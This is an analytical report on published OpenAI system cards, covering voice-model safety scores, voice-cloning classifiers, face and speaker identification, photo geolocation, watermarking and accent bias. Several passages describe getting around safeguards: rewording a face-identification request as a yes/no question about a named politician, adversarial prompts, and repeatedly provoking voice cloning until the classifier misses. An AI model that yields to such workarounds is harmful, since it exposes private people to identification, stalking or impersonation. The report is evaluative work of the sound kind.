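The table below shows the main results. Each pair lists the score for the older Advanced Voice Mode first, then the score for its replacement. At launch, GPT-Live-1 was the default for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else.

| Category | GPT-Live-1, production | GPT-Live-1 mini, production | GPT-Live-1, synthetic | GPT-Live-1 mini, synthetic |
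|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Hate | No score | No score | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
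| Gore | No score | No score | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The clearest improvement was on illicit behaviour, where GPT-Live-1's failures on production prompts fell from 26% to 3%. On mental health, GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic prompts but no better on production prompts, possibly because training had taught it to handle clear-cut cases without helping it much with real, messy conversations. On emotional reliance, it also improved on synthetic prompts, but its score on production prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

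These scores belong to the models that OpenAI launched in July. OpenAI has since published a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1.

### How far to trust the improvement

OpenAI built the production test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled well. That is a sensible way to find things to fix, but it biases the comparison. Suppose two students are equally good at history, and a teacher gives the second only the questions that the first got wrong. The second student will almost certainly do better on them. A new voice model would have the same advantage even if it were no safer overall.

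The advantage can't have been that extreme here, because Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.96 on sexual content and on personal data. OpenAI may have chosen prompts that were only similar to past failures. It may also have improved Advanced Voice Mode in the meantime, since it compared GPT-Live with the latest version. Either way, the gains on production prompts are probably partly due to how OpenAI chose those prompts. A comparison with another company's voice model would have helped, but OpenAI published comparisons only with Advanced Voice Mode, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

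Small differences also call for caution. OpenAI described GPT-Live-1 mini's drop on sexual content, from 0.97 to 0.95, as not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. The card doesn't give the number of prompts. On the usual test for comparing two percentages, a drop of that size would not be significant if each model had answered fewer than about 740 prompts. So there may have been a real decline that the test was too small to detect. The same caution applies to GPT-Live-1's rise from 0.96 to 0.97 in the same category, though OpenAI did not add a similar note about its small gains.

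A score's meaning also depends on whether it describes the model or the whole product. In the finished product, separate safeguards can interrupt GPT-Live, play a spoken warning or end the call. The GPT-Live card doesn't specify whether they were running during the scored tests. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a general-purpose model, OpenAI stated that it ran its evaluations without such safeguards. If it did the same for GPT-Live, users would see fewer failures than the scores suggest. GPT-4V's perfect refusal score included the effect of a separate refusal system, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-Live's scores.

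Finally, the scored categories are ones a lab would also test in a text model. OpenAI published no scores for the voice-specific risks its red teamers examined, such as impersonation.

### Why a score of 0.97 doesn't mean that 3% of conversations go wrong

Both GPT-Live tests are challenge sets, which means that OpenAI chose the prompts because they were hard. It stated that the scores do not reflect how the model performs across real usage. To estimate how often a failure happens in practice, one also needs the prevalence of hard conversations, which is how often they occur among all conversations. The calculation is:

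share of all conversations that fail in this way = share that resemble the hard prompts × share of those that fail

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 voice conversation in 10,000 resembles the hard prompts on illicit behaviour. GPT-Live-1 failed 3% of those prompts, so it would fail in three conversations per million (0.0001 × 0.03 = 0.000003). If 1 conversation in 100 resembled them instead, it would fail in 300 per million. The card gives only the 3%, which is consistent with either result.

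The difference would matter at ChatGPT's scale. If 150 million people each had one voice conversation a week, the first assumption would imply 450 failures a week and the second 45,000. Neither total includes failures in ordinary conversations, because a challenge set doesn't test those conversations.

Low scores are just as easy to misread. In its October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 scored only 0.273 on a hard set of mental health prompts. OpenAI had built the set around replies that its existing models were getting wrong, and it warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 mishandled nearly three-quarters of all mental health conversations.

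OpenAI has sometimes published prevalence figures too. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that such signs appear in about 0.01% of messages. It also reports that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 92% of cases on a set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health.

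Readers can't multiply 0.01% by the remaining 8% to conclude that eight messages in a million get a bad reply, because the two figures describe different sets of conversations. The 8% comes from hard conversations that cover mental health more broadly. OpenAI selected them for their difficulty, so the model probably fails less often on a typical message. The prevalence estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI finds such rare conversations difficult to detect.

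A lab can avoid the multiplication by measuring failures directly in live conversations. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported early results from such measurements for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which it said can pick up changes in how people use a model. Its hard test conversations, which are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, stay closer to a "worst case". OpenAI could do the same live measurements for voice. In the GPT-Live card, it wrote that its monitoring allows it to measure prevalence, but it did not publish a figure.

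## Can the model copy a real person's voice or face?

Models can copy both voices and faces. OpenAI restricts ChatGPT to a few voices it has chosen, because a speech-to-speech model can imitate any speaker in its audio input. But its image generator accepts photographs of real people and keeps them recognisable, and the company tries to block harmful results.

### Deliberate and accidental copying

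Users may deliberately ask a model to copy someone's voice. The GPT-4o card gives the hypothetical example of a user uploading a clip of a speaker and asking the model to produce a speech in that person's voice. OpenAI expected such a feature to increase fraud and help people spread false information, risks it had already encountered with Voice Engine.

A model can copy a voice without being asked to. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the person talking to it. GPT-4o's system card doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a model like this generates speech by continuing the audio it has received. In a conversation, that audio contains both the user's voice and the model's, and the model may occasionally continue the user's.

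A user will be unsettled if the model accidentally replies in their own voice, but nobody is deceived. The accident matters more as evidence that the model can copy a voice it hears. Anyone who learned to trigger it reliably could clone another person's voice by playing the model a recording of them.

### How the safeguard works

OpenAI's first layer of protection is the set of preset voices, which it created with voice actors. ChatGPT now has nine.

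The second layer is training. The system message, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, includes a sample of the chosen voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on ideal replies spoken in that voice so that the model would learn to stick to it. This training doesn't remove the model's ability to copy voices, which OpenAI relies on to generate ChatGPT's normal voices.

The third layer is a classifier that compares the model's speech with the chosen preset as the audio is generated. If the speaker doesn't match, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends. It presumably needs to analyse some speech before deciding, so a user might still hear a moment of the wrong voice. The card doesn't include the detection time.

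None of these layers checks whether a preset voice sounds like someone else. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson said it closely resembled hers. OpenAI said it had recorded a different actress. A classifier that compares speech with the approved voice would not have flagged Sky, because Sky was an approved voice.

### What the classifier's scores mean for a user

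OpenAI reports that the classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it catches, was 1.0 in English and in other languages, so it stopped every wrong voice in the test. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. This means about one alarm in 25 in English, and one in 20 in other languages, interrupted a model that was speaking in the right voice.

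When ChatGPT cuts off a conversation for this reason, the chance that a deviation occurred is probably far below 96%. Precision depends on how common deviations are, and they are surely much more common in a test of the classifier than in ordinary use.

Suppose the English test had 1,000 clips, 96 with deviations and 904 normal. A classifier that caught all 96 deviations and wrongly flagged 4 normal clips would have a precision of 0.96. Now suppose the same classifier monitors 100,000 real conversations, and the model uses the wrong voice in 10 of them. At the same error rate, the classifier would catch those 10 but also cut off about 440 normal conversations, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

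OpenAI doesn't give the mix of clips in its test, so the real numbers may be much better. But the example shows which users a very cautious classifier harms. OpenAI acknowledged that people speaking languages other than English might be disconnected more often than necessary, and called this a "product quality and usability issue". It is also a quality-of-service harm, of the kind the rest of the card is meant to identify.

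### Does it catch every copy?

Beyond the recall score, the GPT-4o card makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's system "currently catches 100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice" in internal evaluations. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal.

A perfect score is more informative when it comes from more examples. If the classifier misses a share *p* of deviations, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent examples is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. This 95% upper bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

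| Deviations tested, all caught | Miss rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The card gives no *n*, so readers can't tell which row applies.

The result also depends on which examples were tested. OpenAI used clips of its other preset voices, various human voices, and clips in which the model had taken a voice from the prompt. Only the last group contains the fault that worried people. Telling one preset from another is probably easier, since a company will want its preset voices to sound different. The hardest case may be a user who already sounds much like the preset, and the card doesn't report results for such users. It also doesn't define "meaningful". If only obvious deviations count as meaningful, catching all of them is less impressive.

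OpenAI's conclusion about accidental copying could still be right. If GPT-4o imitated its user in 1 conversation in 10,000 and the classifier missed 1% of those cases, 1 conversation in a million would be affected. But this argument relies on accidents being rare, so it doesn't apply to someone who keeps provoking the fault on purpose until the classifier misses it.

### GPT-Live, custom voices and the telephone

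The GPT-Live card gives no equivalent scores. It relies on red teaming, in which OpenAI found the model "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation, apparently without a classifier to block either.

Red teaming can show whether a model will clone a voice on request, but it is poorly suited to ruling out rare accidental cloning. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. The old classifier scores may also not apply to GPT-Live because, unlike GPT-4o, it processes the user's voice while the model itself is speaking, and a classifier might perform differently when two voices overlap.

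At launch, OpenAI said that GPT-Live was "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation" and used predefined voices in ChatGPT. Its product for outside developers is less restricted. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (10 September 2026) announced custom voices for eligible customers, more preset voices in a range of accents and languages, and support for telephone calls.

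When a customer supplies a custom voice, a classifier can check that the model is using that voice, but it can't determine whether the person in the recording agreed. Ensuring consent therefore depends on the checks OpenAI makes before it accepts the recording. In the announcement, OpenAI tells developers to ask its sales team about "eligibility and the request process", but doesn't mention consent.

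When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, it required its partners to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker. It also argued that any wide release should include a way to verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices, and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy. A card could usefully report how many custom voices the company had approved and refused, and how it confirmed consent, which a failure rate for the model would not show.

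Telephone support raises a different problem, because the person on the line may not know that they are talking to a machine, or whose machine it is. Yelp, for example, uses GPT-Live in a phone system that takes restaurant reservations and food orders. Customers call the business, so a false identity is less of a concern than if the system placed the calls.

### Why images follow different rules

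OpenAI could have limited its image generator to invented people, much as it limits ChatGPT to preset voices. But then people could not have used it for many ordinary purposes, such as restoring a family photograph or putting a friend's picture on a birthday card.

The risk grew when image generation moved into the chat model. In its March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o card, OpenAI (2025) identified new risks compared with DALL·E, including photorealistic output and the ability to turn one image into another. A user could now upload a photograph of a colleague instead of describing them in words. OpenAI also allowed users to generate images of adult public figures unless those figures opted out, whereas the model may use only voices that OpenAI has approved.

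Later models produced better likenesses, and OpenAI presented this improvement as both a feature and a risk. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised a model that was "better at preserving the subjects in your reference photos". The accompanying *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warned that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones. OpenAI had given almost the same warning in April in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card.

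For Images 2.5, OpenAI checks each request several times:

- A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
- A second model, which can interpret both text and images, examines everything the user has supplied. It considers the photograph and the instruction together, since a beach photograph and the words "make this more revealing" may each be harmless alone.
- The same model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it.

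OpenAI tested the whole system on a challenge set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The system showed the user an unsafe image in 1.09% of attempts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, the two versions of the model, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The card has no separate score for likenesses. OpenAI includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", along with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and several more topics. In this category, unsafe images got through in 1.64% of attempts with Sunburst and 1.53% with Flare. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit a total of about 914, with 15 failures for Sunburst and 14 for Flare. If 100 of those prompts concerned real people, Sunburst's failure rate on them could be anything from 0%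 to 15%.

Some deepfakes may also be counted under other categories. A fake naked picture of a classmate could come under "Sexual", where Sunburst's failure rate was 0.52%, and a fake photograph of a minister taking a bribe could come under "Political", where it was 0.35%. A lab defending itself under the EU's new ban on intimate images would want a separate figure for sexual deepfakes of real people.

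Both versions scored 0.00% for unsafe images about extremism. The percentages in that row are consistent with as few as 39 prompts, in which case, by the rule of three, the true failure rate on such prompts could be over 7%.

Filters also need a definition of harm, and embarrassment is hard to define. aggregoctt's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy* noted that OpenAI's filters for an earlier model, GPT Image 1.5, usually blocked sexual and violent images, but people could still make embarrassing pictures of someone without their consent. A filter for nudity or blood would not catch a fake photo of a teacher asleep at her desk.

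OpenAI was stricter with video, at least at first. According to its *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI released the video generator in September 2025 to a limited number of invited users and restricted all video uploads, as well as uploads of images showing photorealistic people. The card lists the use of a person's likeness without consent among the new risks. Restricting uploads is closer to OpenAI's approach to voices, because the model then lacks the material it would need to copy a private person.

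Images 2.6 replaced 2.5 in November 2026 and has its own card. By then people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), up from just over 3 billion in September.

### Watermarks and attached records

A provenance signal can help people recognise a fake afterwards, but it doesn't prevent one. OpenAI uses two kinds for images. The first is a record of where the image came from, attached to the file in an industry format called C2PA. This record can hold a lot of detail, but it is easily lost because screenshots don't include it and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures.

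The second is SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. It changes the image in ways that people can't see but software can detect, so it stays with the image even if the attached record is lost. OpenAI presents the two as complementary and acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance".

OpenAI also uses SynthID to watermark supported GPT-Live audio, both in ChatGPT and in developers' products. The company's public verification tool can check audio files, and developers can build the same check into their own services. EU law now requires AI companies to use some kind of machine-readable mark.

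When OpenAI previewed the image version of these tools, techyes' *Openai synthid content credentials c2pa expansion* noted that it covered only images made with OpenAI's own products. A file in which the tool finds a signal very probably came from OpenAI. If the tool finds nothing, the file may be real, it may come from another company's model, or somebody may have damaged the watermark. A newspaper that receives a leaked recording of a politician therefore can't treat a negative result as evidence that the recording is authentic.

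The audio tool is also little help during a frightening phone call, when people most need it, because it checks files and the person on the call doesn't have one. A bank or telephone company could in principle check calls automatically, but the watermark would have to survive the compression that phone networks apply to speech. OpenAI hasn't published detection rates for telephone audio or for recordings edited to remove the watermark.

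### Can listeners recognise a clone?

People are rather bad at detecting AI voice clones without software. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played participants real voices and AI copies of them. When participants heard a copy and a real recording of the same speaker, they judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was real, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

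It is hard to know whether people would do better or worse outside the laboratory. The participants were listening to strangers, and a mother may notice something wrong in a copy of her son's voice that a stranger would miss. But the participants also knew that some of the voices were fake, and they had no reason to panic. A mother who hears her son say he has been arrested has much less attention to spare for how he sounds.

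The researchers made their clones with a specialised service from ElevenLabs, so the experiment doesn't measure how well ChatGPT imitates people. It does suggest that if a general voice model's safeguards failed, listeners could not be relied on to notice cloned voices.

Official fraud figures are even harder to connect to a particular model. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That total includes losses to scammers who posed as banks, government officials, technical support staff or relatives by phone, email or text message. It doesn't separate scams that used cloned voices from those that didn't, and victims would rarely know which software a caller had used. A rise or fall in the total after the launch of a voice model would therefore be weak evidence of that model's effect on fraud.

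The breadth of the category also points to a gap in what the cards measure. Someone who pretends to be from a bank's fraud department can use a preset voice, because the victim has never heard the real employee's. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live's voice layer, so a thousand five-minute calls would cost $250, plus the cost of the model behind it and the phone line. A classifier that checks for the approved voice would correctly let all of those calls through. Stopping them depends on the model refusing to take part in scams and on OpenAI monitoring its customers, and the GPT-Live card has no score for either.

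## Can the model tell who someone is, or where they are?

General-purpose models can recognise at least some public figures from their faces, and can sometimes work out where a photograph was taken to within a kilometre. OpenAI trains its models to decline requests to name a person from a face or voice, and has published scores for how reliably they decline. It has published much less about location, although models have become far better at locating photographs since 2023.

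### Declining and being unable

A model may fail to name the woman in a photograph because it can't identify her, or because it has been trained not to name people it can identify. The user might see the same reply in both cases, but the protection is different. A user may get round a trained refusal by rewording the question. Rewording won't produce a name the model can't supply, but that protection can disappear when the lab releases a better model or connects the old one to a search engine. Private people are probably protected mostly by the model's inability to identify them, because few captioned pictures of them exist for it to learn from, whereas celebrities depend on the refusal.

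OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people in public collections of photos of celebrities and members of Congress. It used photos of its own employees to represent private and semi-private people. The model refused more than 98% of the requests, and its accuracy was 0%. OpenAI measured that accuracy after it had steered the model away from answering, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4V was unable to recognize the politicians.

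OpenAI measured the ability itself in two other tests. In one, the model was given a reference photograph and had to find the same person in one or more other pictures. In the other, it had to name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture. The first ability is arguably more worrying for private people, because it works without prior knowledge of them. Someone with one photograph of an ex-girlfriend could use it to look for her in pictures of a crowd. OpenAI's policy was that GPT-4V should refuse both to compare two faces and to name a person from their face.

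Later research on GPT-4o shows that rewording a question can get around a refusal. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) used the model to look for leading election candidates in Instagram pictures. When asked to name the person in a picture, GPT-4o usually replied "I cannot identify individuals in images," but it answered when asked whether a particular politician was present. The model may sometimes have relied on other clues, such as a name on a campaign poster. Even so, a user with a shortlist of names could try them one by one.

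*Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4 on faces alone, using 2,000 pairs of pictures of the same person and 2,000 pairs of different people. GPT-4o correctly judged some borderline pairs that AdaFace, a specialised face recognition system, got wrong. The researchers picked those pairs as illustrations, so they don't show that GPT-4o is better overall, but GPT-4o was still making the kind of comparison that GPT-4V was supposed to refuse.

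### What a 98% refusal rate leaves

Suppose users ask a model to identify somebody in a photograph 1,000,000 times. That volume is an assumption, since OpenAI doesn't publish the real one. At a refusal rate of 98%, the number of requests the model does not refuse is:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.98) = 20,000

Some of those 20,000 replies would be wrong, which refusal tests don't usually measure. In *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark of how well models piece together private information about individuals, the scoring instructions count any attempt at an answer as "not refused", even a wrong or irrelevant one. The estimated number of successful identifications is the number of replies multiplied by the share that are right. If a quarter were right, the model would correctly identify people in 5,000 cases. OpenAI's 0% accuracy for GPT-4V implies a number close to zero, at least for photographs like those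 in its tests.

Wrong answers can do harm too. If a user photographs a man near a playground and the model misidentifies him as a convicted sex offender, the user may well act on it.

A single refusal rate also mixes casual users with determined ones. In its card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) separated ordinary requests from adversarial ones, written to get around the refusal. Both models, and the older o1, scored 1.0 on the ordinary requests. On the adversarial ones, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. A stalker is more likely than a curious tourist to keep rewording a question, so the adversarial scores are probably the better guide to the cases that matter most.

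### Recognising a voice

OpenAI saw speaker identification as a risk mainly for private people, and for public figures in obscure recordings, and it also mentioned surveillance. It trained GPT-4o to refuse to name anyone from the sound of their voice, but allowed it to identify speakers from what they say. If a caller introduces herself as Maria Lopez, GPT-4o may repeat the name.

Famous quotations are a slightly odd exception. If a random person reads out "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should give the speaker as Abraham Lincoln, but it should refuse to identify a celebrity who reads out a random sentence. Lincoln is not the person in the recording, so the model is naming the author of the words. The rule makes more sense as a limit on evidence, under which the model may use anything a transcript would contain but not the voice.

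OpenAI scored both sides of this rule, before and after safety training:

| What GPT-4o should do | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify the speaker | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answer | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Both scores rose, so OpenAI did not improve the first by lowering the second. The released model still refused about 17% of the requests it should have answered. That seems tolerable, since a user who wants the source of a quotation can type it into a search engine.

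OpenAI did not report how often GPT-4o could correctly name a speaker when it tried. The early version's refusal score of 0.83 means it failed to refuse 17% of the time, but those answers could have been accurate identifications or just guesses. For faces, OpenAI did test the ability separately.

OpenAI published no score of either kind for GPT-Live and said only that red teamers had examined speaker identification. The card also includes a "personal data" score, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether any of the prompts asked the model to recognise a voice, so readers can't treat it as a speaker identification score.

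### Finding a place from a photograph

A photograph can endanger someone even if it doesn't reveal their name. For example, a selfie taken on a doorstep may be enough for a stranger to find the house.

For GPT-4V, OpenAI tested what it called broad geolocation, such as naming the city in a picture. It used public image collections, including one based on GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level views. OpenAI concluded that the model could generally get no further than the city, which made it less likely that a user could find a person's precise location "via the model alone". It also saw benefits, such as helping users search for a place. Its list of requests that GPT-4V should refuse about people in images included requests for their identity but not their location.

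That reassurance now looks weaker. In early 2025, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues) tested general models on pictures from Google Street View. Many had a median error below 300 kilometres, so at least half of their guesses fell within that distance of the true location. This is accurate enough to find the right part of a country, but not a house. In April, OpenAI released o3, which can crop and transform an image and search the web while it reasons. The Statesman reported that locating photographs with ChatGPT had become a popular pastime within days of the release.

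Street View pictures are a poor substitute for the photographs people post of themselves. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DoxBench, a benchmark of 500 iPhone pictures taken around California. The researchers staged selfies and scenes at private homes, some with house numbers or licence plates in view. They asked 13 models where each place was and checked whether the answer fell within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres), the radius California privacy law uses to define "precise" location.

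With three guesses per picture, GPT-5 got within the legal distance for 22.03% of the pictures. The reasoning models averaged 11.61% with one guess and 14.95% with three. Excluding Anthropic's Claude models, they were about twice as accurate as 268 people recruited online, who had little or no experience of the task. The models did worse on pictures of homes than on selfies in public places. They did worst on pictures where the clues appeared only in reflections, such as on a car's bodywork, and got within the legal distance for only 3.54% of those with one guess.

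Luo and colleagues left the Claude models out of that comparison because the models seldom gave a verifiable address. The models may have declined to answer or been unable to work out the address. The benchmark's accuracy score doesn't distinguish refusal from inability, so a low score doesn't establish that a model would stay safe if somebody found a better prompt.

Newer models can locate photographs more precisely. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in November 2026 on 4,536 photographs from Flickr. The table shows the share of photographs that each model placed within a given distance of the true location.

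| Model | 100 metres | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Google) | 7.54% | 24.34% | 41.03% | 54.92% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 5.73% | 17.17% | 28.95% | 40.26% |

The prompt told the models that they had to answer, and the researchers counted any refusal as a miss, so these figures could understate the models' ability. They could also overstate it, because the models may have seen these public pictures and their coordinates in training. Jiang and colleagues checked for this and found that each model placed only about 0.5% of the photographs within 10 metres of their true location, so outright recall seems rare. The results aren't comparable with those from DoxBench, because Flickr users presumably upload more pictures of tourist sights and fewer of homes.

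The same study suggests that an ordinary chatbot is now better than a specialised tool at locating photographs by someone whose other pictures are not in the tool's database. GeoRanker, a system that looks up similar pictures in a database, placed 25% of the Flickr photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken when its database held other pictures by the same photographers. When the researchers removed those pictures, its accuracy fell to 12%. The system had partly been matching photographs to their photographer, perhaps by the camera or the photographer's habits, and using the location of that person's other pictures.

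The words "via the model alone" have also become less relevant, because models now come with other tools. *GEO-Detective* (2025) gave a model external tools and let it work in several steps. The model became more accurate on difficult pictures and answered "unknown" less than half as often.

### Do current system cards still measure this?

OpenAI's recent system cards for general-purpose models contain little information about whether the models can identify people or locations. The image tests in the o3 card covered person identification but not location. Those in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, and the card has no section on identifying people or places. The vision section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers disallowed requests that combine text and images, and doesn't mention identifying people or places.

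OpenAI may still run these tests privately, but readers can't compare GPT-6 Astra's refusals with o3's. The last statement about location in these cards is three years old and out of date. It said that the model usually identifies nothing more precise than the city.

Location would be harder to score than identity, because some requests deserve an answer, such as a traveller's question about which cathedral is in an old postcard. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) argues that the right level of detail depends on the scene. A precise answer may suit a landmark but reveal too much about a private home. The paper's method adjusts the model's internal calculations as it writes, so that the level of detail suits the picture. A lab could test whether a model does this by showing it both landmarks and homes, then counting the answers that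 reveal too much and those that are needlessly vague.

### Describing a face without naming it

Be My Eyes' blind and partially sighted testers gave OpenAI a strong reason not to adopt the strictest policy on faces, which would be to refuse to discuss them at all. They wanted descriptions of the people around them, people in social media posts, and themselves. A refusal would deny blind people information that sighted people get by looking.

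The requests were often personal. OpenAI quotes one tester who called it "incredible" to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died. Refusing in that case would seem to protect no one's privacy.

The accessibility argument is weaker for names. A sighted passenger can see the face of the woman opposite on the train but can't learn her name by looking at her. A system that named strangers would tell blind users more than sighted people can see. It would probably name them for everyone, since a model can't verify that a user is blind, and the strangers wouldn't have agreed to be identified. OpenAI also cited laws on facial data and the risk of biased results as reasons for caution.

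The argument for naming people is stronger when the user knows them, since sighted people can recognise their friends. A blind man at a party may want to know whether his sister has arrived. Under OpenAI's compromise of describing people without naming them, he would hear that a tall woman with short grey hair was standing by the door, and would have to work out whether she was his sister. One possible improvement would be to let users store photographs of relatives who had agreed to it and have the model look only for them, but this would require comparing two faces, which GPT-4V's rules prohibited.

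Even the compromise partly conflicts with OpenAI's other rules, because a useful description of a stranger often includes an approximate age, and OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse most questions about age and race. The company said it hoped to eventually find a way for blind people to identify others "just like sighted people do". It left open whether blind people should receive special consideration in the meantime.

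Be My Eyes dealt with the risk of mistakes separately, by telling users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street, and by letting them switch to a human volunteer at any point. A volunteer who recognized a celebrity could presumably name her, so a blind user could still find out who she was despite the restriction on the model.

### Bystanders, smart glasses and recordings

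A camera that stays on, such as one in smart glasses, records whoever walks past, whereas a user who uploads a photograph has at least chosen that picture. OpenAI's outside testers used live video with GPT-4o in their last phase, but the identification scores in OpenAI's system card are for voices. GPT-Live launched without live video, so its card doesn't cover identifying people from it.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how someone could add face recognition to such a camera. They sent video from Meta's smart glasses to a program that picked out faces and looked them up on PimEyes, a face search engine. A language model then extracted names and other details from the web pages PimEyes found. The model never had to recognise a face, so a perfect score for refusing to identify people would have made no difference.

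Labs also keep some of what users record, including the voice conversations that OpenAI used to test GPT-Live. Those users had agreed to share their audio, but anyone else recorded, such as a child who interrupts or a colleague on speakerphone, may not have. OpenAI doesn't say whether it looks for these voices or removes them. Names are fairly easy to remove from a transcript, but a friend would still recognise the speaker's voice in the recording.

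The GPT-4o card describes a similar limit for pictures. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 3, it began a trial that let people opt images out of training. OpenAI made digital fingerprints of those images and used them to remove every copy from the data for the GPT-4o models. This works for a photographer who has the file, but a bystander in the background of somebody else's holiday picture would first have to know that the picture exists.

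## Does the model treat people differently by accent or appearance?

Many models treat people differently by accent or appearance, although the difference ranges from negligible to large depending on the model and the task. A model may work less well for some people, for example by getting a caller's surname wrong because of her accent. A separate problem is that a model may get every word right but still rate her as less competent because of how she sounds. Training on more varied speech should reduce the recognition errors, but it won't necessarily change the ratings.

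### What 27 voices can show

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a varied set of voices so that it would perform equally well for everyone. To check this, the company used Voice Engine to read test questions aloud in three of its own preset voices and in 27 voices based on English samples from men and women from a wide range of countries. Two of the tests (TriviaQA and part of MMLU) mostly require factual knowledge, and the other two (HellaSwag and LAMBADA) require common sense or ask the model to continue a passage. On all four, GPT-4o did "marginally but not significantly worse" with the 27 voices than with the preset ones. OpenAI also found that, overall, the model's refusals did not vary by voice.

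An average over 27 voices can hide a serious problem with a few of them. Suppose GPT-4o scored 10 points lower for three of the speakers and the same for the other 24. The average would fall by only 1.1 points (10 × 3 ÷ 27), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample could also miss a problem entirely. If the model handled the accents of 5% of English speakers badly, there would be about a 25% chance (0.95^27) that 27 randomly chosen speakers included none of them. Even if the sample included one, a low score might be due to that person's voice and not their accent.

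The test also covered only what GPT-4o heard in English. Red teamers noticed that the model sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent. This may only irritate a fluent listener, but it matters more to someone learning pronunciation from the model. OpenAI listed the problem among limitations whose fixes were at an early stage, and did not give a score.

### Harder tasks reveal larger gaps

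Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, tested nine models on 11,200 spoken multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean. They also found fairly little difference by accent or gender, though quiz questions may be an easy test of how well models handle accents. With a male voice, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 82% of the English questions correctly in an American accent, 81% in a British one and 80% in an Indian one. The models were much more sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the answer options.

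Accents seem to matter more when a model has to get exact details right. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial voice models on calls from simulated customers who wanted to return goods or change orders. A model succeeded only if it left the shop's database in the correct state. The researchers ran 114 retail tasks with American-accented callers, then changed only the accents.

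| Company | Tasks completed, American accents | Tasks completed, varied accents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% |
| xAI | 48% | 30% |
| Google | 45% | 44% |

These percentages mean that OpenAI's model completed 13 fewer tasks, xAI's 21 fewer and Google's one fewer. On a simple test that treats the two sets of calls as independent, chance could explain OpenAI's drop but could not easily explain xAI's. The callers' voices were synthetic, so Ray and colleagues called the accent results "indicative rather than definitive". They tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, which is older than GPT-Live.

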